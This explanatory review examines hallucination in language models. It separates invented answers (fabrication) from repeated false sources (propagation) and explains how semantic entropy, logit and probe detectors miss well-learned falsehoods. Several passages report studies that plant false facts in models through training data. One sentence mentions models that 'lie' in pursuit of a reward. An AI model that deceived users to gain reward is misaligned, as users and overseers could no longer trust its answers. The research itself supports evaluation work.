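# Fabrication and the repetition of false sources in hallucination evaluation

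## Inventing an answer and repeating a false source

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that is sometimes false. Researchers usually call this false text "hallucination". Hallucination evaluation measures how often a model produces it and whether software can detect it without a person checking every answer. Hallucinations can have quite different causes, so a method that detects one kind may miss another.

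When asked what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot, GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, answered that they may develop arthritis. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) lists this among the false answers that mimic human misconceptions. Many people believe the claim, and it will have appeared often in the web text that a model learns from. Suppose a second model answered that the habit slowly turns the fingernails blue, a claim that appears in no text anywhere. The arthritis answer is an example of *propagation*, a false answer that faithfully repeats a false claim in the training data or in text that someone supplied to the model. The fingernail answer is a *fabrication*, a false answer with no source in either place.

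In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. The model probably invented these dates, since it is hard to imagine a separate false source for each one.

Bixonimania, an eye complaint made up by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, is an example of propagation. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team posted two blog entries and two research reports about it in early 2024. By April, Microsoft's Copilot was describing it as a relatively rare condition and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*,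 Osmanovic Thunström recalls that a chatbot went through conjunctivitis and allergies first, and reached bixonimania only after the user had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. The answers came only a few months after the posts, so some of these systems may have found the reports through a web search rather than in their training data. Either route counts as propagation. A single reply can also combine propagation with fabrication, for instance if a chatbot takes the disease from the fake report and makes up its prevalence.

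### How models produce answers and how researchers score detectors

A developer first pretrains a model on a very large body of text. The model learns to assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the tokens before it. Pretraining does not label sentences as true or false, so a common falsehood shapes the probabilities in much the same way as a common truth. Rare facts cause a different problem. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leads to errors even when the text contains none, because some facts follow no pattern from which a model could work them out. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect the model to give false answers on at least a fifth of birthdays. Developers then refine the model in a second stage, post-training, often to reduce such answers.

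A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which its training data is said to contain little or nothing. Outsiders can seldom check this date, so Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) used the older model GPT-J in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. GPT-J's training text is public, so they could be sure that it contained nothing from after 2020.

Many systems add *retrieval*. Before the model answers, software searches the web or a private collection for relevant passages and places them in the prompt. This gives the model information that is newer or more specialised than its training data, along with any mistakes in the passages.

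Because a model outputs probabilities, software can draw several different answers to the same question, a process called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how much the samples vary from the most likely wording. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers per question at temperature 1, and one more at 0.1 to represent the model's best answer. They computed *semantic entropy*, which measures how widely the sampled answers are spread across distinct meanings and is zero when they all have the same meaning. Semantic entropy is the best-known *uncertainty-based detector*, a method that flags an answer as false when the model's samples or probabilities indicate uncertainty.

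Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. A detector that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, Farquhar and colleagues report an average of 0.790 for semantic entropy, against 0.691 for a cruder measure that treats two phrasings of the same answer as different answers. AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks answers, not what share of the answers it flags are false.

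### The world and the source as yardsticks

To call an answer a hallucination, an evaluator has to compare it with something. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is given a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and is then asked where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general questions might not, because it is true.

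As Liu and colleagues recount, "hallucination" first described machine translations unrelated to the original sentence. Researchers working on summaries then applied the term to any statement that the source document did not support, including true ones. As models began to answer questions without a document, it came to mean a fluent statement that is factually wrong.

Suppose a user asks where the 2024 Summer Olympics took place, and supplies a document with the question. The true answer is Paris.

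| Answer and document | True in the world? | Does the source support it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris"; the document names Paris | Yes | Yes | Correct and grounded |
| "Paris"; the document names Mars | Yes | No | True but ungrounded |
| "Mars"; the document names Mars | No | Yes | Propagation |
| "Cape Town"; no text names Cape Town | No | No | Fabrication |

The two yardsticks agree on the first and last rows and conflict on the others. The document about Mars comes from *HalluLens* (2025), where Bang, Ji and colleagues count the answer "Paris" as a hallucination because it contradicts the text the user supplied. They add that a developer has to decide whether following the input or stating the facts matters more in a given application. "The source" is also ambiguous in this example, because a model whose training data extends past the Games has good support for "Paris" in that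 data and none in the document.

Liu and colleagues try to make such choices explicit. In their scheme, an evaluator specifies a reference world *W*, which fixes what is true for the task; a view *V*, the part of that world the model can observe; and a conflict policy *P*, which determines what happens when sources disagree. A truth function *T*, which depends on *W* and *P*, then labels every claim in an answer as true, false or unknown. The answer hallucinates if at least one claim is false. "Mars" is therefore true if *W* is the document, but a hallucination if *W* is the record of the Olympic Games. In their worked example of retrieval, they stipulate that the retrieved documents are correct and override the model's memory. Under that policy, a model cannot hallucinate by repeating a false document. This is a reasonable rule for testing whether a model follows its documents, but it excludes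 propagation from the count of hallucinations.

### Definitions that disagree about repeated falsehoods

Bang and colleagues exclude propagation most explicitly. They define hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the training data or the input, and reserve "factuality" for agreement with the world. A statement that any part of the training data supports is not a hallucination, even if it is controversial or wrong. By this definition, GPT-3 did not hallucinate about knuckles, and Bang and colleagues argue that researchers are wrong to treat TruthfulQA as a hallucination benchmark.

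The definition is clear but difficult to apply, because evaluators rarely have the training data of the model they test. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. To test cases where no source exists, they ask about things that do not exist, such as an invented Hong Kong bookstore. A false answer that a model learned from another website would presumably still count against it on the Wikipedia questions, although the definition exempts such answers.

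Ramesh and colleagues go further. In their main text, hallucination means false information, normally information that the training data do not support. Under their formal definition, any claim without support in the model's training data is a hallucination, even if it is correct. They treat the training data as the only source of truth because they want to know what a model has learned from them. The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) has a similar category, "procedural hallucination", for answers that are correct in every statement but rest on flawed reasoning or lack a proper basis in the training data.

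An experiment by Ramesh and colleagues shows that the choice of measure can change a result. They compared ordinary training with differentially private training, which adds noise so that nobody can infer whether a particular record was in the data. Graduate students rated claims from the models' articles for truth and for support in the original Wikipedia article. Among the 15 articles that had scored poorly on an automatic check, the average truth rating barely changed with private training (from 0.18 to 0.17), while the support rating fell by about half, from 0.19 to 0.09. Among 15 better articles, truth fell from 0.51 to 0.43 and support from 0.54 to 0.32. The samples are small, but an evaluator who had looked only at truth would have found a much smaller decline.

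Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed changes them. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D, under identical instructions. They exclude cases in which a model is consistently wrong because it trained on erroneous data, systematic failures of reasoning, and "lies" in pursuit of a reward. They think these have different mechanisms and that grouping them all together is unhelpful. In its OATML blog post, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, the group warns that the method will not catch a model that has learned incorrect facts.

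Confabulation only partly overlaps with fabrication. A model might alternate between two claims it learned from different websites, one of them wrong. The wrong answer would then be arbitrary but still have a source. A model might also invent an answer and give it every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a false answer that keeps the same meaning in every sample a *self-consistent error*. They leave the cause open, with misconceptions in the training data and biases from later training as two possibilities. Repetition of a false answer therefore does not by itself show that the model learned it from a false source.

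Kalai and colleagues do not have to distinguish invented falsehoods from repeated ones, because their proof assumes that the training data contain only valid statements, so no false answer can have a source there. The proof therefore covers both their own definition of hallucinations, as plausible falsehoods, and the definition others use, as output without grounding in the training data. They expect error rates to be higher with realistic data.

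Most current benchmarks compare answers with the truth, so they count invented answers and those repeated from false sources together. *HalluScore* (2026) classifies an answer that contradicts verified sources as a factual hallucination, but a wrong answer given with visible hesitation as only an error. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) deducts points for a wrong answer and treats an admission of ignorance more leniently. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, uses the SimpleQA-Verified questions to calculate how often a model declines to answer when it does not give the right answer. Two of the three leading commercial-grade models it compares almost never declined, and *Jais 3* describes their wrong answers as guesses. Some may well be, but a model that repeats a false claim from its training data is not guessing in any useful sense, and the score does not distinguish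 between the two.

Lin and colleagues built their 817 questions around "imitative falsehoods", false answers that are likely given the training text. They distinguished these from errors that arise because a model learned too little, as when GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123 (it is 152,643). They acknowledged, however, that a model may fail one of their questions because of its unusual wording, so a false answer on a benchmark of misconceptions is only probable evidence that the model is repeating a false source.

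### What depends on the distinction

Inventing an answer and repeating a false source need different remedies. Kalai and colleagues attribute much fabrication to how developers grade models. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, which is always at least as good as abstaining. With a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, the expected score becomes 2*p* − 1, and guessing beats abstaining only when *p* is above one half. This rule rewards abstaining when the model is unsure, but it does little about a falsehood that the model has learned well, because the model's probabilities favour the false answer. To fix that, developers have to correct the data or check the answer against something outside the model.

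Model size may also affect the two errors in opposite ways. Lin and colleagues expected larger models to make fewer errors from poor learning but more imitative ones, and the largest models of 2021 were generally the least truthful on the researchers' questions. Post-training has changed a great deal since then, so the trend may not hold for current models, but the reasoning explains why improving general accuracy need not reduce both errors.

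Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, illustrate the difference in harm with a medical exam question about a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease. Two versions of the Llama 3 model chose the same wrong answer, tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. When the researchers shuffled the options, one version changed its choice, which might at least alert a doctor who asked twice. The other chose tetracycline every time. For consistent errors like this, they recommend filtering unreliable training data or fact-checking against external sources. However, the test does not show that any text recommended tetracycline for pregnant women. The model could have overextended advice that is sound for other patients, in which case cleaning the data would not help.

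In the same study, models scored similarly on TruthfulQA and on the medical benchmark Med-HALT, with about 25 to 30% of answers correct. Most errors on TruthfulQA were consistent across variations of the prompt, but a much larger share of those on Med-HALT changed with the prompt, which suggests that the models were often guessing. Similar accuracy scores can therefore call for quite different remedies.

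The two kinds of error also differ in who is responsible. No outside author contributed to the three false birthdays, and the people who could have prevented them are those who trained, graded and deployed the model. In the bixonimania case, researchers planted the claim, a preprint server hosted it, and some scientists cited the fake studies. Companies let the claim reach their chatbots even though, as Smithsonian magazine reports, the studies thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise and at least one stated that the entire paper was made up. When a business supplies its own documents through retrieval, a false answer may be the fault of whoever maintains those documents, and replacing the model would not correct it.

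The distinction also affects how a detector's score should be interpreted. A low semantic entropy indicates that the model would probably give the same answer again, but whether this makes the answer likely to be true depends on what the model learned from. A detector's published AUROC also depends on the mixture of errors in the test, because AUROC averages over all the wrong answers. For illustration, a detector might rank a fabrication as more suspicious than a correct answer nine times in ten, but a propagated falsehood only five times in ten. If propagation accounts for a tenth of the wrong answers, the AUROC is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86. If it accounts for half of them, the same detector scores 0.70. Farquhar and colleagues note that the wrong answers in their own evaluation include consistent errors from the training data, which their method is not suited to detect, so they regard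 their scores as a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations.

### Stale answers

Some false answers repeat a source that was once correct. Bang and colleagues describe a model with a knowledge cutoff of September 2023 that names the Tokyo Games of 2021 as the latest Summer Olympics. The answer was correct at the cutoff but became wrong when Paris held the 2024 Games. They classify it as a factuality failure rather than a hallucination because it agrees with the training data.

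This is a *stale answer*, one that was true when its source was written but is false now. The two measures in the table would group it with propagation, because it is false and the source supports it, but it needs a separate count because nobody published a falsehood. Ganesh and colleagues group outdated information with myths and flawed sources as causes of persistent error, which makes sense for their purposes because all of these can produce the same wrong answer on every attempt. But the remedies differ. Removing every statement that was false when written from the training data would not change the Tokyo answer, whereas newer data or a web search would probably correct it.

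Whether a model has repeated an error or outdated information depends on when its source was written. A 2025 web page that called Tokyo the most recent Summer Games would have been wrong when it was published, so a model that repeated it would be propagating an error. The model's answer would read the same if it came from a page that was correct when written but had since gone out of date. To classify the answer, an evaluator needs to know which source the model drew on and its date.

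## Why a well-learned falsehood looks certain to a detector

### How a common claim becomes the probable answer

Pretraining rewards a model for giving a high probability to the text in its training data, including pages that are wrong or out of date. Kalai and colleagues describe cross-entropy loss as the usual measure of success. It is the average of −ln *p̂*(*x*) over the training text, where *p̂*(*x*) is the probability the model gives to a passage *x*. The higher the probability the model gives a passage, the smaller the loss on that passage.

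Suppose 100 pages discuss what happens to people who crack their knuckles, and 80 say the habit causes arthritis while 20 say it is harmless. If the model gives "arthritis" a probability of *q* and "harmless" the remaining 1 − *q*, its average loss is −0.8 ln *q* − 0.2 ln(1 − *q*). This is lowest, at about 0.50, when *q* = 0.8. A model that gave the true answer a probability of 0.8 would have a loss of about 1.33. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is true, so training pushes the model towards the false one.

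Real training is more complicated, because a model learns many claims with the same parameters and may generalise from one to another. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested how far frequency decides which answer a model prefers by training small models from scratch on mathematical problems with both correct and incorrect solutions. In one condition, all the incorrect solutions followed a single false rule. When these made up 60% of the solutions, the models gave the false solution the higher probability in 72% of pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. When they made up 80%, the figure was 90%. In almost every test where the two were equally common, the models showed no preference for the correct solution.

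Errors that followed no rule did worse. A model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solutions 59% of the probability when half of the training solutions were correct, and 36% when only a fifth were. The incorrect answers split the rest because they disagreed with one another. A popular myth is closer to the single false rule, since everyone who repeats the knuckle story names the same disease. The results fit the simple calculation well, although one false rule in the study lost some probability to the correct answers. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger.

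*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) continued training pretrained Qwen2.5 models on text about 52 ordinary facts. Some of the text was correct, and some gave a plausible wrong answer, such as Marseille for the capital of France. When a tenth of the new text was wrong, the models gave the planted falsehood in 5–9% of their answers. That share rose to 27–33% when half the text was wrong, and to more than 55% when nine-tenths was. The share of answers that were neither the correct answer nor the planted one stayed between roughly 25 and 35%, so the falsehoods mostly replaced correct answers. The experiment did not measure entropy, which makes it only indirect evidence about detectors.

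Heavier repetition has a stronger effect. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on statements of the form "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country. The models then preferred the false capital to the true one in 95.8 to 100% of direct comparisons.

Developers can use post-training to correct falsehoods they know a model has learned. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that it reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The falsehoods that survive are presumably those nobody thought to correct, which would also make them harder for evaluators to find.

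### How errors arise from clean text

Fabrication needs a different explanation, because by definition there is no false text for the model to match. Kalai and colleagues provide one by comparing writing text with the simpler task of judging it. They divide all the plausible strings a model might produce into valid ones, *V*, and errors, *E*. A classifier then has to tell valid strings from errors in a mixture where half the strings come from the training text, which the proof assumes to be valid, and half are errors picked at random.

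Any language model can serve as this classifier. One simply accepts a string as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Suppose that the classifier wrongly accepts a tenth of all the errors. Each of these has a probability above 1/|*E*|, so together they have a probability of more than a tenth, and the model will write one of them more than a tenth of the time. Mistakes in judging therefore become mistakes in writing. Once the proof also allows for valid strings that the classifier rejects, the result is

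err ≥ 2 · err<sub>iiv</sub> − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err<sub>iiv</sub> is the classifier's error rate ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The factor of 2 appears because errors make up only half of the mixture. The second term is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration by comparing the share of the training text that lies above the threshold with the share of the model's own output that does. Pretraining tends to keep *δ* small, because a model with a large *δ* could reduce its loss just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

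For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, the proof relies on the singleton rate, the fraction of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the data. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of seeing something new from the share of things seen exactly once. If many birthdays appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. The full theorem subtracts correction terms from the singleton rate. With 100 million training examples and perfect calibration, these total about two percentage points for birthdays, which lowers the bound from 20% to 18%.

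The bound applies to base models, which have only been pretrained. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated as a model of text.

The theory helps explain why uncertainty-based detectors work. If the training text doesn't include someone's birthday, it provides little basis for favouring one date over another, so the probability spreads over many dates and repeated samples disagree. False claims in the training data are another source of error, which Kalai and colleagues list under "garbage in, garbage out" but don't treat formally. These claims can concentrate the probability on a false answer, as in the knuckle example.

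### Semantic entropy step by step

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to measure this spread in three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times and record the answers. The only thing that changes between attempts is the random seed.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" form one group. A second language model judges the entailment. To save time, it compares each new answer with only one member of every existing group.
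3. Work out the share *p* of the probability that belongs to each group and compute *H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*, where the sum runs over the groups.

The standard version calculates *p* from the probabilities of the sampled sentences, adjusted for length. A discrete version uses the fraction of samples in each group, so a group with three of the ten samples has *p* = 0.3. The discrete version performs about as well and needs no access to the model's probabilities. With ten samples, *H* ranges from 0 when all the answers agree to ln 10 (about 2.30) when no two agree.

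The second step, grouping answers by meaning, can go wrong. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service gave the year in some samples and the full date in others. The method treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer. In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues describe the opposite mistake. The method grouped "brain" with "central nervous system", although the question was about which of them encephalitis inflames.

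The sampling method can also make a well-learned falsehood look more certain than it is. Farquhar and colleagues use nucleus sampling with a setting of 0.9, which at each step keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens that together make up at least 90% of the probability. Suppose a true and a false answer differ at a single token, and the false one has a probability of 92%. The true answer then never appears in any number of samples. Without this restriction, ten samples would all give the false answer only about 43% of the time.

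### Four sets of ten samples

The following cases are invented, and the model's main answer is false in each. *H* comes from the discrete version.

| Case | Samples in each group | *H* | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common myth: knuckle-cracking causes arthritis | 10 | 0 | Propagation |
| The birth month of an obscure botanist, which no text gives | 5, 3, 2 | 1.03 | Fabrication |
| The opening year of a bridge, on which two websites disagree | 6, 4 | 0.67 | Propagation |
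| The birthplace of a minor French painter, which no text gives | 10 | 0 | Fabrication |

For the botanist, the answer is March in five samples, June in three and January in two. Semantic entropy is designed to detect this kind of disagreement, and here it is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03.

For the bridge, six samples repeat the wrong year from one website and four repeat the right year from the other, so *H* = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.67. The answer looks uncertain even though the wrong year has an identifiable source. For the painter, the model has no information and gives Paris every time, because Paris is the most common birthplace among the French painters in its training data. *H* is therefore zero, as it is for the myth.

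A detector that flags everything above 0.5 would catch the botanist and the bridge but miss the myth and the painter, and each pair contains one fabrication and one propagated falsehood. Uncertainty and origin are therefore separate properties. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, describes low semantic entropy as "suggesting factual grounding". That is reasonable only if most of what the model has learned about the subject is true and it has few strong default answers like Paris.

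Some evidence suggests that the two less familiar patterns occur in practice. *DYNAMICQA* (2024) starts from the hypothesis that facts which change over time leave several competing answers in a model's probabilities, and so raise its entropy. The same reasoning should apply when one of the competing claims was never true. In the bushfire experiment by Tian and Rizoiu, models learned from Facebook posts which claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson, when police had charged 24 people over deliberately lit fires. The models asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, but only seven of these gave the figure of 183, while others gave 133, 18 or 13. Sampling such a model on the number of arrests might well show high entropy, even though every answer repeated the same false story.

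The clearest examples of strong defaults come from models that read images. *Revealing Epistemic Uncertainty in MLLMs via Causal-Invariant Masking* (2026) describes a model that kept identifying a dish as Japanese, probably because the background contained Japanese writing. Semantic entropy was low, although nothing in the picture falsely described the food. Text models make similar errors. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. They attribute the error to the model being poorly suited to counting letters, partly because it processes text in chunks of several letters. With only two answers, *H* cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69, so this error could look just like the conflict between the two websites.

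Post-training may also turn uncertain inventions into fixed ones. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a comparison showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that more than 68% of one class of confident errors in post-trained models persisted when the researchers sampled ten more answers. It calls these errors "stable false attractors", but the term does not indicate whether false text caused them.

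Rephrasing the question does not show where an error came from either. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) vary the wording, the instructions and the sampling settings to see whether the model ever gives the right answer. If it does, they call the original error a semantic illusion. If it never does and never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation. Farquhar and colleagues use that word in nearly the opposite sense, although Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers. Kim and colleagues suggest that errors persist because the knowledge is missing or inaccessible. That would explain the painter example, but a model that had learned a myth thoroughly could fail the test in the same way. The label also depends on how many variations one tries, since a single correct answer changes it. In their experiments, the labels became fairly stable after about ten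 rephrasings.

### Token probabilities, agreement and logits

The oldest detectors use only the token probabilities of a single answer. These are often summarized as perplexity, the inverse of their geometric mean. If every token in the arthritis answer has a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1/0.9, or about 1.1, close to the minimum of 1. If a model picks a birthday almost at random, with a probability of about 1/12 for the month and 1/30 for the day, the perplexity of those two tokens is about 19. A detector that flags high perplexity would therefore catch the invented birthday but miss the arthritis myth. It would also flag some true answers because there are many ways to phrase them. Semantic entropy solves this problem by grouping answers that have the same meaning.

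A related method measures the entropy over all possible next tokens, so it also accounts for the alternatives to the chosen one. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, found this signal useful overall, with an AUROC of 0.757 across four families of models. But the signal was reversed for citations, where the models gave invented references a higher probability than real ones. Like the painter's birthplace, an invented reference can look certain without having a source, because it can follow the usual format and combine common surnames with common title words, whereas a real one may contain an unusual name.

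Other methods check whether a model's samples agree with one another. The best known is SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023. It takes a passage the model has written, samples more passages from the same prompt, and scores each sentence of the original by how well the samples support it. *SelfCheck-Eval* includes a simpler version that counts the words in all the samples, treats near-synonyms as the same word, and marks an answer as suspicious if its words are rare among them. These methods rely on the assumption that invented details vary between samples.

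When the model has learned a falsehood well, "arthritis" appears in almost every sample and counts as typical. If nine samples name arthritis and the tenth correctly calls the habit harmless, the method marks the tenth as suspicious.

Semantic Energy uses information that probabilities discard. A model gives every possible token a raw score called a logit, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that depend only on the differences between them. If only two tokens were possible, logits of 10 and 5 would give the first token a probability of 99.3%, and so would logits of 3 and −2. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue that the size of the logits indicates how much relevant training the model has had. Their method samples and groups answers as semantic entropy does, but scores each group by its average negative logit, with a lower score indicating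 a more reliable answer.

This allows the method to rank answers even when all the samples agree. In those cases semantic entropy is zero for right and wrong answers alike, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5, while Ma and colleagues report 0.59 to 0.67 for Semantic Energy. If their interpretation of logits is correct, Semantic Energy should help most with answers like the painter's birthplace, where the model is consistent despite having seen nothing relevant. But the model has seen a widespread myth many times, so the myth's logits should be high for the same reason as those of a widespread truth. Ma and colleagues note that entropy is a faithful measure of uncertainty only if the training text matches the real world and the model matches the training text. Logits may help detect a mismatch between the model and its training text, but it is not obvious how they could help detect errors in the text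 itself.

### Classifiers trained on hidden states

An internal-signal detector uses signals from inside the model as it produces an answer. The most common design is a small classifier, or probe, that takes the model's hidden states as input. These are the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Farquhar and colleagues built a probe to compare with semantic entropy. They asked a model 400 questions from a dataset, recorded the final hidden state for each, labelled every answer as right or wrong, and fitted a logistic regression to predict the label.

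What a probe learns depends on those labels. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids the extra computation of repeated sampling by training a probe to predict semantic entropy from a single answer. The arthritis answer would be labeled "low entropy", just like a well-known truth, so this probe learns to pass it. *ShED-HD* (2025) explains that other probes are trained directly on whether answers are correct, in which case the arthritis answer would be labeled "wrong". If the hidden states of learned falsehoods differ consistently from those of learned truths, such a probe could learn to detect propagation, which a measure of disagreement between samples by definition cannot do.

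A well-learned falsehood could differ from a truth in several ways. The training data may include pages that debunk the myth, and these may leave some trace in the model even when the myth remains the most probable answer. Questions about folk remedies may also resemble one another, so a probe could learn that answers to them are often wrong. Or the falsehood may fit badly with the rest of what the model has learned.

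In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents for each of a set of invented facts, such as that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then used probes to test whether the model represented these claims in the same way as genuine knowledge, and often it did. The exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge of the world, such as an inverse-cube law of gravity. Probes could also distinguish genuine knowledge from false facts supplied only in a prompt. A probe may therefore catch an absurd falsehood, or one that the user supplied, more easily than a plausible one from the training data.

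How a falsehood reaches the model may matter too. Tian and Rizoiu had their models answer yes-or-no questions about capitals and used the answers to choose a city from eight cards. Models trained on false statements almost always preferred the false capital when asked directly, but in this task they chose it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on true statements. A detector could in principle look for such inconsistencies. But these models had learned short statements written to a template, whereas the varied documents in the study by Slocum and colleagues produced false beliefs that carried over to related tasks. The news stories, forums and health advice that have repeated a myth for decades are probably more like those varied documents.

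When a probe outperforms the model's own probabilities, the improvement may come from catching errors other than well-learned falsehoods. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) found that probes' advantage over the model's probabilities often lay in better calibration on uncertain answers. The probes did not necessarily get more answers right with high confidence, which catching a well-learned falsehood requires. More recently, Kim and colleagues found internal signals more informative than outputs for errors that persisted through every rephrasing. This is encouraging, but those errors include both learned falsehoods and strong defaults, so the signal may come mainly from the defaults.

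A probe may also learn to recognise plausibility instead of truth if nearly all its true examples sound plausible and its false ones sound absurd. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested language models for a similar confusion. The researchers showed each model examples of obvious truths and obvious falsehoods, such as the claim that the Renaissance began in Japan, and then asked it to judge surprising truths and common misconceptions. Performance went up and down as pretraining continued.

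The labels need a reliable source of truth. Someone who believes that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis will label an answer that says so as correct, and the probe will learn to accept it. Cues the probe learns from one subject may also not work on another. Farquhar and colleagues' probe could detect errors other than arbitrary ones, but it did worse when tested on questions from a different dataset than its training questions.

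### Doubt about wording, lack of knowledge and falsity

Researchers often say a detector measures a model's "uncertainty", which can mean several things, including uncertainty about how to phrase an answer. A model can split its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" even when all of its likely answers name the same city. Perplexity includes this uncertainty about phrasing, and semantic entropy largely removes it.

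*Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) uses the standard distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, which here describes two causes of uncertainty about meaning. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question itself. "Who won the World Cup?" has many correct answers if the user does not name a year or a sport, so a model's sampled answers may differ even when all are true. More training data would not change this. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and more data can in principle reduce it.

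Researchers disagree about which kind of uncertainty semantic entropy measures. Ma and colleagues argue that it captures only aleatoric uncertainty. That seems too strong. A model's sampled answers about an unknown birthday vary because the model lacks the information, even though the question has only one right answer. Farquhar and colleagues do not try to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, and the entropy of a single model's answers probably mixes them.

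The doubt a model expresses in words differs from semantic entropy, which measures how much its sampled answers disagree in meaning. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) scored answers for phrases such as "I'm not sure" and compared the scores with semantic entropy. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation ranged from 0.05 to 0.59 across three sets of questions. A model that always replies "I don't know", for example, has a semantic entropy of zero because all its replies mean the same. Ji and colleagues improved detection in most of their tests by combining the two measures, mainly to find answers that sound confident while the samples disagree. A well-learned falsehood lacks this mismatch because its wording is confident and the samples agree.

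*Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) lists wrong internal knowledge as one cause of hallucination, alongside insufficient knowledge or reasoning ability, excessive randomness and a lack of faithfulness. It concludes that uncertainty can often reveal the other causes, but wrong knowledge usually comes with low uncertainty. The term "epistemic" can obscure this, because a model with no epistemic uncertainty sounds like one that knows the facts. If 95% of the training text on a question gave the same false answer, a model that reproduced the text's frequencies perfectly would give that answer 95% of the time, with an entropy of only about 0.20. It would have nothing left to learn about the text, so more text with the same proportions would not change its answer.

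## Detector performance on errors that models repeat

If a model has learned a falsehood well, most of its samples will contain it, so a detector that checks for disagreement between samples should miss it. To measure how much accuracy detectors lose as a result, Tan and colleagues sorted models' errors by whether the model repeated them, then scored detectors on each group separately.

### Sorting errors by whether they recur

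Tan and colleagues used science questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA. For each question, they took the model's greedy answer, which is generated by always picking the most probable next token. Llama 3.1 70B compared this answer with the reference answer, and a manual review of 300 of its verdicts found one disagreement. When the greedy answer was wrong, the researchers drew 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5. They classed the error as self-consistent if all 15 samples meant the same as the greedy answer, and as inconsistent otherwise.

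Whether an error counts as self-consistent depends on sampling settings such as temperature, as well as on what the model has learned. A temperature of 0.5 squares each token's probability and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model has learned about knuckle-cracking from conflicting pages, and gives "arthritis" a probability of 0.8 and "harmless" 0.2. At a temperature of 1, the chance that all 15 samples are "arthritis" is about 3.5%. At 0.5, the probability of "arthritis" rises to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94, and the chance of 15 such samples rises to about 40%.

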